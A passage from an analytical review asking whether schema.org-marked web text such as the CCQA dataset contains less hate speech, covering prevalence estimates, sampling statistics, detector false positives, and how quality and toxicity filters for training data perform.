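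Much product markup, by contrast, appears to be sparse. In *On using Product-Specific Schema.org from Web Data Commons*, Selvam and Kejriwal (2020) examined about 300 million product entries from the November 2018 crawl. They called an entry valid if at least five of its ten most common properties had plausible values and its name was shorter than its description. Only 10.66% passed. An honest shop could fail this strict test by listing just a name, a picture and a price, so the result is better evidence of sparse markup than of spam.

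Selvam and Kejriwal also tested the language declarations in the product data, which matters for CCQA because it took valid declarations as a sign of careful curation. In a sample of about 10 million pieces of text, they compared the declared language with the one a classifier detected. The two disagreed often enough in each of the ten most common languages that they advise against trusting the declarations on their own. The classifier makes mistakes too, but a page can declare a valid language and still name the wrong one.

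### Hateful, hyperpartisan and false-news sites

None of these studies compares markup on hateful, hyperpartisan or false-news sites with markup on other sites. The large surveys count formats and types, and the studies of errors check whether labels and values are plausible. We therefore don't know from them whether hateful pages carry markup less often than harmless ones, which is the most important question for a filter.

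The difference may be small, because hateful publishers can use the same content-management systems and plug-ins as everyone else, and those that sell advertising or merchandise want visitors from search engines. But some hateful text may be on old forums and hand-built sites whose software adds no labels, and the filter would exclude it.

A small difference in markup rates would reduce the share of hateful pages only slightly. For example, if 1% of all pages are hateful, and 51% of harmless pages but only 45% of hateful ones have markup, keeping only marked-up pages would lower the hateful share to about 0.88%. It would also discard almost half of the harmless pages. Question markup could produce a larger difference because it is much rarer, but that would also need measuring.

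A researcher could measure this by taking a list of sites that independent reviewers had classed as hateful or unreliable, matching each with an ordinary site of similar size and subject, and looking up both in the Web Data Commons files. In April 2026 Sulaiman, who was researching fact-checking, asked the project for its data on the NewsArticle type. Bizer replied that the team had not extracted that data and lacked the capacity to do so, but he pointed to the public files and a program for extracting it.

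Schema.org also has terms that relate more directly to editing. The property verificationFactCheckingPolicy lets a news organisation declare how it checks facts, and the type CorrectionComment labels a correction. In May 2026, according to PPC Land, between 1,000 and 10,000 domains used verificationFactCheckingPolicy and fewer than 1,000 used CorrectionComment. A filter based on these terms would fit the idea of an edited page better than one that looks for questions, but it would keep very little text. A false-news site could also pass it easily by declaring a fact-checking policy that it did not follow.

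## How common is hate speech in web text, and could a check of 400 examples rule it out?

The CCQA paper gives no rate of hate speech for pages with schema.org markup. Estimates for web text in general range from about 1 document in 2,000 to 1 page in 16, mainly because researchers used different detectors and definitions. At the lowest rate, a random sample of 400 unfiltered documents would probably contain no hate speech.

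### Estimates for web pages

Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's November/December 2020 crawl, filtered the pages by language, and ran three hate speech detectors on the remaining 5.8 million. The simplest flagged pages with at least three matches to a list of terms from Hatebase, a collection of hateful language. It flagged 6.38% of pages, but would have flagged 17.78% with a threshold of one match and 1.16% with a threshold of ten. HateSonar, an older type of classifier that relies on hand-designed features such as word frequencies, flagged 4.02%. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%.

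These totals are similar, but the detectors flagged different kinds of content. When Luccioni and Viviano read a sample of the flagged pages, they found that the word list picked up racial slurs, while HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The paper doesn't report what share of the flagged pages was hateful, and the 6.38% could include, for example, a history article that quotes three slurs.

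Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft tried to separate "toxic" pages, which promote harm (for example, by stirring up racial hatred), from "topical" pages, which discuss it (for example, a news report about a riot). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million English pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. In the category "Hate & Violence", it labelled 0.2% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, and 0.3% of the pages in each of C4 and FineWeb. The category also includes endorsements of terrorism and targeted harassment, so the rate for hate speech alone may be lower.

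GPT-4o's rate for Common Crawl is at least 20 times lower than the rates from the three older detectors. One reason may be that those detectors confuse discussion of hate with hate. GPT-4o labelled 0.2% of Common Crawl pages as toxic in this category and another 1.2% as topical. But the two labels together cover only 1.4% of pages, so unless GPT-4o missed a great deal, the older detectors probably also flagged many pages that had little to do with hate.

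Two experts labelled 491 pages to test GPT-4o. It found 61% of the pages they considered toxic in this category, and 73% of the pages it put there belonged. It had particular trouble with pages that report someone else's hateful statements. These percentages can't be used to correct the 0.2%, because the researchers chose the test pages to cover every type of harm, and about 9% of them were toxic in this category. The true rate for Common Crawl could be higher or lower than 0.2%.

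Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, drew 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an open training dataset that comes mostly from sources such as Common Crawl and C4. They used several language models to check each document against three definitions of extremism, then used GPT-4o mini to recheck the flagged documents. Gemma 4, the most cautious of the first models, flagged 390 documents across the three definitions, and GPT-4o mini also flagged 217 of them. Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that both models had flagged. Ten were extremist and six were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The others included news reports, angry partisan writing and political posts that were impossible to judge out of context.

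About half of the flagged texts were therefore extremist or hateful, which suggests roughly 100 such documents in the sample, or 1 in 2,000 (0.05%). Nikolaev and Mattheis treat this as a lower bound because they had no good way to check the documents that the models rejected. The models were also screening for extremism, so they may have missed hateful jokes or stray insults. Even at this rate, Dolma's roughly 5 billion non-code documents would include 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. The 16 documents that Mattheis confirmed all came from different sites, so blocking a few notorious sites would probably remove only a small part of the total.

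In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search engine for whole training datasets and looked up lists of slurs and swear words in the FineWeb family of datasets. They report the number of hits per term, which is not a rate of hate speech, and some of the hits were harmless. The top results for a German phrase meaning "shut your trap" included a translation page and a band's coffee mug. A search for "transtrender", an insult for transgender people, found some hostile text, but also an essay against using the word and the website of an investment firm called Transtrend.

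### Rates for pages, posts and passages

Some other studies count posts or short passages, and their rates can't be compared directly with rates for pages, because a long page is more likely to contain a hateful sentence. If every 100-word passage had an independent 0.1% chance of being hateful, about 2% of pages with 20 passages would contain at least one hateful passage.

For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and three people labelled each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher model, reports a similar figure for the model's training data, but its 0.8% is the share of short passages that a detector scored as toxic, a broader category than hateful.

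| Source | Unit | Category and method | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and Viviano | Web page | Hate speech, three detectors | 4.02% to 6.38% |
| Mendu and colleagues | Web page | Promotion of hate or violence, GPT-4o | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Nikolaev and Mattheis | Document | Extremism or hate speech, models and an expert | At least about 0.05% |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Tweet | Hate speech, human labels | 0.7% |
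| *Scaling Language Models* | Passage of up to 100 tokens | Toxicity, one detector | 0.8% |

This table doesn't show whether tweets are more or less hateful than web pages. The method can change the result even when the unit stays the same. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten large datasets, used both a classifier and a word-based method to find documents with toxic language. The lowest rate for any dataset was about 1% with the classifier and 0.01% with the word-based method.

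### How false positives swamp a rare category

Detectors can greatly overstate the rate of something rare. Suppose that 1,000 pages in a million are hateful, a prevalence of 0.1%, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless pages. It would flag 800 hateful pages and 19,980 harmless ones. The estimated prevalence would be about 2.1%, roughly 20 times the true rate, and fewer than 4% of the flagged pages would be hateful.

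This also happens in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a classifier that scored web documents for harm of any kind. When the researchers rechecked 975 documents it had rated severe, they confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found that 61% were benign. Typical false positives included spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets.

Tests on unrepresentative text can overstate how well hate speech detectors work. Tonneau and colleagues measured detectors by average precision, a score that is high when a detector ranks hateful posts above the rest. The detectors averaged 87.2% on a set of purpose-built test cases, 40% on existing academic datasets and only 9.4% on the random tweets, partly because they often confuse offensive posts with hateful ones, and offensive posts are much more common.

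False positives are especially troublesome when comparing pages with and without markup. The table below continues the invented example. Each row has a million pages, and the detector catches 80% of the hateful ones in every row.

| Pages | Hateful | Hateful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without markup | 1,000 | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| With markup, half as much hate speech | 500 | 400 | 19,990 | 20,390 |
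| With markup, same hate speech but tamer vocabulary | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |

In the second row, the marked-up pages have half as much hate speech, but the number of flagged pages falls by only 2%. A researcher would probably conclude that markup makes no difference. In the third row, the marked-up pages have just as much hate speech as the others, but the harmless ones contain fewer words that trigger false flags, so the detector wrongly flags 1% of them instead of 2%. The number of flagged pages falls by nearly half, which makes the filter look very effective.

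The remedy is to have people read a random sample of the flagged pages from each group. Of every 1,000 flagged pages, they would find about 39 hateful ones in the first row, 20 in the second and 74 in the third. A formula in *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian tweets, can be rearranged to turn such results into an estimate:

prevalence = share flagged × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of flagged pages that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful pages that the detector flags. Recall is harder to measure because the missed pages are scattered among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones.

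### CCQA's check of 400 pairs

Huber and colleagues had people judge 400 random question-answer pairs from their dataset on whether the question made sense, whether it gave enough context for a perfect system to answer it, and whether the question and answer made sense together. "How blue is the number 7?" fails the first test. "What languages do you speak?" fails the second, because nobody can answer it without knowing who "you" is. Of the sampled questions, 86% were answerable. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true.

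A hateful question-and-answer pair could pass all three tests. For example, "Why do shopkeepers watch Tavian customers?" is a clear question, and the answer "Because Tavians are thieves" fits it.

In their ethics statement, Huber and colleagues raise the risk of hate speech and of gender and racial bias, then add that their human evaluation showed "no signs of the above mentioned biases". But they don't report asking the annotators about hate speech or bias, defining either term, or using a sample of unmarked pages for comparison. The remark therefore seems to be an impression formed while reading for another purpose. It still has some value, since someone who checks whether an answer makes sense would probably notice a racial slur.

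Dinzinger and colleagues later cited the check in support of their own dataset, WebFAQ, but only for the claim that most such pairs are sensible and answerable, which the check supports.

### What zero cases in 400 can rule out

Suppose that the annotators did look for hate speech and found none. If a share *p* of all pairs is hateful, a random pair is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and 400 random pairs are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^400. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

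(1 − *p*)^400 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/400) ≈ 0.75%.

A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives almost the same answer: after *n* random cases with no hits, the bound is about 3/*n*. For CCQA's 130 million pairs, 0.75% is roughly 970,000. A sample of 400 with no hits is compatible with any number of hateful pairs from zero up to about that many.

Finding no hate speech in 400 question-answer pairs would rule out the highest estimates. If 4% of pairs were hateful, the chance of drawing 400 harmless ones would be about 1 in 12 million. But if the rate were 0.2%, as in GPT-4o's labels for Common Crawl, the chance would be 45%, and at 0.05% it would be 82%. At either of these lower rates, 400 random items from an unfiltered collection could easily contain no hate speech too. The rates are for whole pages and documents, so a clean sample may be even more likely for unfiltered passages as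 short as question-answer pairs. The check is therefore very weak evidence that the markup filter removed any hate speech.

The bound assumes that the 400 pairs are a random sample of the whole dataset, as the paper describes them, and that the annotators recognise every hateful pair. If they recognised only half, the bound would double to about 1.5%, or 1.9 million pairs. An annotator could easily miss a coded insult in a language they read poorly. Less than half of CCQA is in English, and the paper does not give the languages of the 400 pairs.

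A larger sample would help. The number of random pairs needed for a 95% chance of at least one hateful pair is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

A random sample needs about 3,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of hate speech if the prevalence is 0.1%, and about 6,000 if it is 0.05%. Estimating the prevalence takes a larger sample, because a single case shows only that hate speech is present. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that in moderation on online platforms, too, the prevalence of rarer content is harder to estimate precisely.

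The check is even less informative about social bias. The gap between "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4, for example, appeared only in counts of the positive and negative words near each term. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, a researcher would need roughly 590 such words near each term, even if every word were an independent observation. The 400 pairs contain about 40,000 words, based on CCQA's averages of 43 words per question and 57 per answer, and most pairs probably mention neither group.

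### The comparison that the claim needs

Even a precise rate of hate speech in CCQA would not show that markup helps, because that requires comparing pages with and without markup. The two groups should match in language and topic, and should come from the same crawl because rates may vary over time. Researchers should also compare passages of similar length, because CCQA keeps short question-answer pairs and most pages are longer.

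Topic alone can give marked-up pages a much lower rate of hate speech than unmarked pages. Suppose that 0.01% of travel pages and 1% of politics pages are hateful, whether or not they have markup. If 90% of the marked-up pages are about travel and the rest are about politics, 0.11% of them are hateful. If the unmarked pages are split evenly between the two topics, their rate is 0.51%, almost five times as high.

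Less hate speech is useful, whatever the reason, to a developer who is willing to train a model mostly on hotel pages, though that developer could select travel pages without the markup. The markup would not help anyone who needs text about politics or religion.

Mendu and colleagues found that C4 and FineWeb contain more pages about news, law and society than Common Crawl does, and fewer shopping pages, which they attribute to quality filters. This difference in topics may be one reason why the rate of toxic "Hate & Violence" pages was no lower in the filtered datasets than in Common Crawl.

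Researchers can also control for how often groups are mentioned. *BeanCounter* (2024), which describes a dataset of business documents, warns that a random sample can miss very toxic text because it is so rare. The paper therefore looks at sentences that mention demographic groups, and compares them with a sample from C4 in which each group term appears equally often. A similar comparison for schema.org would test how pages with and without markup treat the groups they mention, so hotel pages would not look better just because they mention none.

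To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% at the usual 5% significance level, a direct comparison would need about 23,500 labelled random pages in each group, or 47,000 in all. At a minute per page, that is nearly 800 hours of reading for one annotator. That is a lot of work, but Tonneau and colleagues' annotators made about 720,000 judgements for HateDay, though on tweets, which are much quicker to read than web pages.

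## Do other filters that favour curated text remove hate speech?

Research on schema.org markup hasn't settled whether marked-up pages contain less hate speech, but researchers have measured some effects of older filters that use other signs of curation. In the most direct test, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) found that classifiers meant to select good writing kept most of the sentences that harm detectors had flagged, and that flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering. Some curated sources, such as Wikipedia and business filings, score low for toxicity, but books can score high.

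### Four other ways to find curated text

One approach is to use only sources with an established reputation. Google trained BERT, an early language model, on English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 books. Stranisci and Hardmeier call such sources authoritative because the research community had already accepted them, and note that BERT's developers added no filter for quality or harm. The developers relied on whatever editing the text had already received.

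To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts that users had voted up to a score of at least three, a sign that a few readers had found the link worthwhile. It also excluded some sexually explicit and offensive forums. OpenAI called the dataset WebText, and other researchers later built a public imitation called OpenWebText.

Selecting pages that received at least three upvotes on Reddit is a loose form of curation, because users of a racist forum may upvote racist pages. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) traced at least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, or 3%, to links on forums that Reddit had banned or restricted. Despite OpenAI's exclusions, GPT-2's training data included at least 4,000 documents that users had shared on the banned forum WhiteRights.

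For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a quality classifier to choose Common Crawl pages that resembled Wikipedia, WebText and books, on the assumption that such pages were probably worth learning from. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, according to Dodge and colleagues, and the remaining pages supplied 60% of the model's training data.

The builders of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, held hackathons at which language-technology researchers drew up a list of sites to crawl. Someone who knows a country's websites may recognise a racist newspaper by its name, however well it is written. But it is hard to judge individual pages from a list of sites, and a respectable newspaper may have an unpleasant comment section. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that BLOOM's builders also removed texts with a high proportion of words associated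 with pornographic spam.

### How a quality classifier works

To build a quality classifier, developers first choose the text that it should favour. For its LLaMA model, for example, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. Developers then take a second group of pages at random from Common Crawl as examples of ordinary web text. These pages are not necessarily bad.

Next, a program counts the words on each page, and sometimes the pairs of neighbouring words. Training assigns a positive weight to words that are more typical of the favoured text and a negative weight to words that are more typical of the random pages. "Century" might raise a page's score, for example, and "basket" might lower it. For a new page, a simple classifier of this kind adds up the weights and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

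*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)).

Here each *x* is the count of one word, each *w* is that word's weight, and *b* is a constant.

Finally, the developers decide which pages to keep. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, a paper on a large open dataset, followed GPT-3's method, which leaves part of the decision to chance. A page with score *s* survives with probability

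1 / (2 − *s*)^*α*,

where a higher *α* makes the filter stricter. Gao and colleagues set *α* to 3. A page with a score of 1 then always survives, a page with 0.9 survives about 75% of the time, and a page with 0 has a one-in-eight chance. Their filter kept 24% of pages at this setting, compared with 59% at *α* = 1 and 6% at *α* = 9. They chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed.

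None of these steps uses a label for hate speech. A classifier could still learn to penalise hateful pages if they were common in the random group and rare in the favoured one, but they are rare in both. When GPT-4o labelled Common Crawl pages, it marked 0.2% as promoting hate or violence. At that rate, 50,000 random pages would include about 100 such pages. Shop pages, menus and advertisements are much more common, so they probably have more influence on the classifier's weights. Words such as "slavery" and "racist" also appear in Wikipedia's history articles. A fluent essay claiming that an ethnic group is inferior could therefore score higher than a harmless list of second-hand bicycles.

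### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier first surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and datasets, most of which they found through six public leaderboards. They sorted the methods for excluding harmful text into eight groups. Four are the approaches used for BERT, WebText, GPT-3 and BLOOM. The others are toxicity classifiers, word lists and similar rules, blocklists of web addresses, and "safety policies" that developers mention in little detail. For ten of the models in their table, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a method. They conclude that developers have lost interest in filtering pre-training data for harm and now concentrate on later stages of training.

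The survey wrongly lists Gopher among the models that used quality classifiers. *Scaling Language Models* explains that DeepMind decided against a classifier trained on a "gold" set of text, partly because it could erase some dialects. The survey also wrongly says that Gao and colleagues, who created The Pile, used a profanity detector to remove toxic text. They used it only to measure profanity, because they preferred documenting problems to eliminating them. Neither error affects the experiment that followed.

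Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples from the August 2024 Common Crawl archive, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names and matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people, which they built mainly from Wikidata, a public collection of facts. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database.

They then applied seven filters to the text that mentioned these people. Two were word lists, the C4 blocklist and a refined version of the Hatebase list. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments; profanity-check, which Gao and colleagues had used; and a classifier from the Dolma dataset. The last two were quality classifiers, one trained to recognise Wikipedia articles and the other OpenWebText documents. Each quality classifier was trained on 50,000 documents from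 its favoured source and 50,000 random ones.

The toxicity classifiers often disagreed. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those that Dolma's classifier flagged. A developer's choice of classifier therefore determines how many sentences count as harmful and which ones.

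Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether the quality classifiers removed harmful text. They took all the sentences that any of the other five filters had flagged and counted how many the classifiers kept.

| Quality classifier | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept | Change in the share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% | about 6% higher |
| Trained on OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% | about 26% higher |

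The last column follows from the other two. If a filter keeps a fraction *k* of all sentences and a fraction *h* of the flagged ones, the flagged share is multiplied by *h*/*k*, which is 0.905/0.85 = 1.06 for the first classifier and 0.693/0.55 = 1.26 for the second. If 3,000 of 100,000 sentences were flagged, the OpenWebText classifier would keep 55,000 sentences, including 2,079 flagged ones, and the flagged share would rise from 3% to 3.8%. Removing 45% of the sentences at random would leave the expected share at 3%.

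The number of flagged sentences does fall, by 9.5% and 30.7%. But developers usually need a certain amount of text, and would replace what they removed with more pages that passed the same filter. The filtered training text would then contain more flagged sentences than the same amount of unfiltered text.

One of these figures is uncertain. The final version of the paper gives the share of flagged sentences that the Wikipedia classifier kept as 90.5% in the table but 93.5% in the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier's 2025 preprint has the same mismatch. If 93.5% is correct, the flagged share would rise by 10% instead of 6%.

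### Were the flagged sentences hateful?

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality "is not a proxy of safety". Their result supports this for sentences that the five filters flag, but many of those sentences have little to do with hate speech. C4's blocklist accounts for about two-thirds of all flags, calculated from the removal rates, and its most frequent matches were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". The most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "slave", which is common in history articles, and "married to", so a biography that said whom an actor was married to would count as harmful.

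The experiment could also have missed much of the worst hate speech, because it covered only text that named someone in the database, and hate speech often attacks a whole group. For example, "Tavians are vermin, and we should drive them out of town" names nobody, so it would never have reached a sentence-level filter. Hateful pages about politicians or footballers were more likely to be included.

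The quality classifiers were also fairly crude. To save computation, they assigned all words to 1,000 slots, so a slur could share a slot, and therefore a weight, with many unrelated words. A larger classifier might score hateful text differently, though it would still be trained on few hateful pages.

Other evidence points the same way, however. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored documents in C4 and The Pile for quality, using the classifier Google developed for PaLM and GLaM, and for toxicity, using Perspective. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low ones. High-quality and low-quality documents differed little in profanity, toxicity or sexual content. The researchers stress that "quality" and "toxic" here mean only that a document triggered a classifier. Still, they used a different quality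 classifier from Stranisci and Hardmeier and did not restrict the comparison to text about named people, so those two limitations cannot explain the whole pattern.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that books are part of the explanation. Books in The Pile had unusually high scores for toxicity, profanity and sexual content, but also high quality scores. A novel can be well written and still contain insults. PaLM's classifier was trained on books, among other sources, so it is not surprising that it favoured them.

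### Whose names the filters removed

Stranisci and Hardmeier also compared how often each filter removed mentions of men and women, and of "Western" and "post-colonial" people. The "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
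|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The filters that target harmful text removed women's names more often than men's overall. The gap was large for profanity-check and Dolma's classifier but tiny for Perspective, which removed about four extra mentions of Western women per sample. The filters did not consistently disadvantage post-colonial people. C4's blocklist removed their names less often than those of Western people of the same sex, while the Hatebase list removed them more often.

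Occupations help explain the gap between men and women. Among the Western women whose names the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. A developer may want some of these removals. But the filters also removed the names of actors, singers and writers. A sentence that mentions sex can come from a film review or a report of a court case.

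The quality classifiers, by contrast, removed men's names more often. Stranisci and Hardmeier warn against treating this as a side effect of removing harmful text, because these classifiers kept most of the flagged sentences. The classifiers may instead have removed text such as sports results, which are full of men's names and look nothing like an encyclopaedia article, but the paper did not test that explanation.

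### Which curated sources score low for toxicity

*Scaling Language Models* reports that Wikipedia had the lowest toxicity of the sources in Gopher's training data, and Longpre and colleagues found that it had half the average profanity of The Pile. These findings are compatible with the poor results of the Wikipedia-trained classifier, because Wikipedia's editors can read and delete an insult, while the classifier only checks whether a page's words are typical of Wikipedia.

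*BeanCounter* found in a matched comparison that sentences mentioning demographic groups were also less toxic in business filings than in C4. The reduction was statistically significant for every group term except "heterosexual". Companies have strong legal and commercial reasons to check what they file, but they also rarely need to discuss the subjects on which people become hateful, even when a filing mentions a group.

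Data on news sites offer some support for the idea that editorial standards reduce toxicity. Gehman and colleagues matched documents in OpenWebText with ratings of each news site's factual reliability. Less reliable sites tended to have a higher proportion of toxic documents, though the link was moderate (a rank correlation of −0.35, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The ratings also measure how reliable the reporting is, which is a stricter standard than having an editor.

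Curation by votes does worse. The table below compares figures from Gehman and colleagues and from *Scaling Language Models*. In each row, text counts as toxic if its Perspective score is at least 0.5.

| Dataset | How developers selected it | What they scored | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Books | Sentences | 9.1% |
| WebText | Reddit votes, some forums excluded | Documents | 4.3% |
| OpenWebText | Reddit votes | Documents | 2.1% |
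| Gopher's training data | Web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code, with simple filters | Documents | 0.6% |

Gopher's training data had the lowest rate, although its developers rejected quality classifiers. They filtered their main set of web pages with Google's SafeSearch, which screens for explicit content, and with rules about length, punctuation and repetition. The mixture also included computer code, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one choice. BookCorpus had the highest rate, which is consistent with what Longpre and colleagues found for books. The BookCorpus examples that Gehman and colleagues print are fiction, and in one of them a character shouts abuse at another.

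WebText was twice as toxic as OpenWebText, even though OpenAI had excluded some offensive forums from WebText. But Perspective flagged slightly less of WebText (5%) than of OpenWebText (5.5%) for "identity attack", its category closest to hate speech. Choosing the less toxic dataset would therefore not have reduced hate speech, at least by this measure.

*What's In My Big Data?* compares OpenWebText, whose pages were selected by votes, with C4, a general crawl filtered with a blocklist. Its classifier found toxic language in 16.5% of OpenWebText's documents and 5.75% of C4's. Most of this gap may come from the way the study counted, because a single flagged sentence made a whole document count as toxic, and OpenWebText's documents are more than twice as long on average (about 4,750 characters, compared with roughly 2,000). If toxic sentences were equally common in both datasets and spread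 at random, the difference in length alone would raise C4's 5.75% to about 13%.

The same study's word-based measure gave its highest rate, 16.6%, for a collection of scientific papers, possibly because of medical terms. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with profanity-check, which treated the German article "die" as profane, so they scored only English sentences. They found that most parts of The Pile were less profane than its Common Crawl pages. Those parts include patents, court opinions and mathematics exercises, which would probably have few swear words even without an editor.

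### What old books and newspapers contain

Editors of old publications applied the standards of their time, so edited text can still contain hate speech. Gao and colleagues considered adding the US Congressional Record, the official record of debates in Congress since 1800, to The Pile, but left it out after finding "a large quantity of extremely racist content". The record includes speeches in favour of segregation.

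Arnett and colleagues studied such material more systematically, using public-domain books and newspapers in nine languages, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. They had the language model Llama 3.1 score two million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice in four areas: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A 1 means the prejudice is only implied, and a 3 means open hatred or a call for violence. Scores were highest for violence, partly because the model reacted to any description of a violent event. In each of the other areas, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0.

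These figures can't show whether old text is more hateful than web text, because the researchers did not score web pages on the same scale. They also checked the model against only 15 passages annotated by people. But the study shows why ordinary detectors are unreliable for archives. One detector the researchers tried gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and excessively high scores to text with words such as "army". In one newspaper collection, "bitch" always meant a female animal.

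A later dataset shows how such scores can mislead. *The German Commons* (2025), a paper on openly licensed German text, reports that on average 95% of paragraphs scored 0 for toxicity and that none scored above 3 in any category. It describes the scale as running from 0 to 7, with scores up to 3 being harmless. But Arnett and colleagues, who built the classifier, gave it only four levels, from 0 to 3, and reserved 3 for the most severe text. If the scores are on that scale, no paragraph could have scored above 3, so the absence of higher scores is no evidence that the text is safe, and some of the remaining 5% may be openly hateful. The high proportion of zeros is still encouraging.

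### Filters that look for harm directly

A developer who wants less hate speech can filter it out directly instead of selecting for good writing. In *Dolma*, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity filter on forum comments that people had labelled as toxic, threatening, insulting or obscene, among other things. Such labels give a classifier information about harm that a quality classifier lacks. The filter can still miss hateful text, since Nikolaev and Mattheis found extremist and hateful documents in Dolma.

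Arnett and colleagues also looked for harm directly but tried to avoid deleting text, because public-domain material is scarce. They trained a small classifier on Llama's scores, and it ran more than 40 times as fast as Llama. Their plan adds a content warning to mildly toxic passages and has a language model rewrite the worst ones, those with a total of 7 or more across the five categories. A passage with a total of 3 or less is left unchanged unless it scored 3 in a single category. A text that clearly expressed racist beliefs in a calm tone would score 2 for race and could pass without a warning. The researchers chose lenient limits to preserve historical text and allow for errors by the classifier.

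The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model from 2025, used a simpler rule and removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Because the cut-off is set separately for each language, the rule would not remove a larger share of Polish documents than French ones even if the classifier gave Polish text higher scores. But it removes 5% whether a language's documents are mostly clean or mostly abusive.

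Most of the documents removed in this way are probably not hate speech. If 0.2% of documents promote hate or violence, at least 24 of every 25 removed documents do not. The filter could still be worthwhile. If the top 5% included four-fifths of the hateful documents, removing it would reduce their prevalence from 0.2% to about 0.04% and keep 95% of the data. By comparison, the OpenWebText quality classifier discarded 45% of sentences, and flagged sentences made up a larger share of what remained. The number of hateful documents in the top 5% depends on the toxicity classifier, and such classifiers often perform poorly on ordinary text. But the filter reduces the share of hateful documents as long as they are more likely than others to be in the top 5%.

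### Would schema.org markup do better?

None of these studies tested schema.org markup, and their results may not carry over to it. A quality classifier scores the words on a page, which a markup filter ignores. The classifier gives high scores to pages that read like articles, including articles about slavery, sex and crime, which may be why flagged sentences survived so often. A filter for question markup keeps a lot of text about hotels and products, which rarely mentions these subjects. It could therefore lower the share of flagged sentences, even though the quality classifiers raised it, without being any better at excluding hateful writers. Results for quality classifiers also cannot show whether hateful pages carry markup less often than harmless ones.

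The studies weaken the general argument that text with a sign of quality must contain less harm. They also suggest that who curates the text matters. Wikipedia and business filings, where people check the text itself, had low toxicity, while WebText, whose pages were selected using Reddit votes, included pages from racist forums. CCQA contains both company answers and Stack Exchange posts, so a single rate for the whole dataset could hide a large difference between them. Votes might still be useful within a moderated forum. When Gao and colleagues added Stack Exchange to The Pile, they kept at most three answers per question, and only those with at least three upvotes. CCQA has no such threshold.

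Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment would be fairly easy to extend to markup. They started from Common Crawl's raw page files, which still contain the schema.org labels, so a researcher could add markup as an eighth filter and compare it with the other seven on the same documents. The new test should include text that names nobody, and people should read a sample of the flagged sentences from pages with and without markup. Otherwise, the test could measure how often marked-up pages name someone's spouse instead of how much hate speech they contain.

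## Is professionally edited text less biased?

Editing does not reliably remove social bias. Word associations learned from news articles reproduce gender stereotypes, and Wikipedia's biographies of people from some groups differ from its biographies of comparable people. Two professionally edited news sites in C4 also differ widely in the words they use near mentions of the same ethnic groups. An edited source can still be less biased than the web as a whole on a particular measure, so the answer depends on the source, the group and the test.

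### Gender stereotypes in Google News

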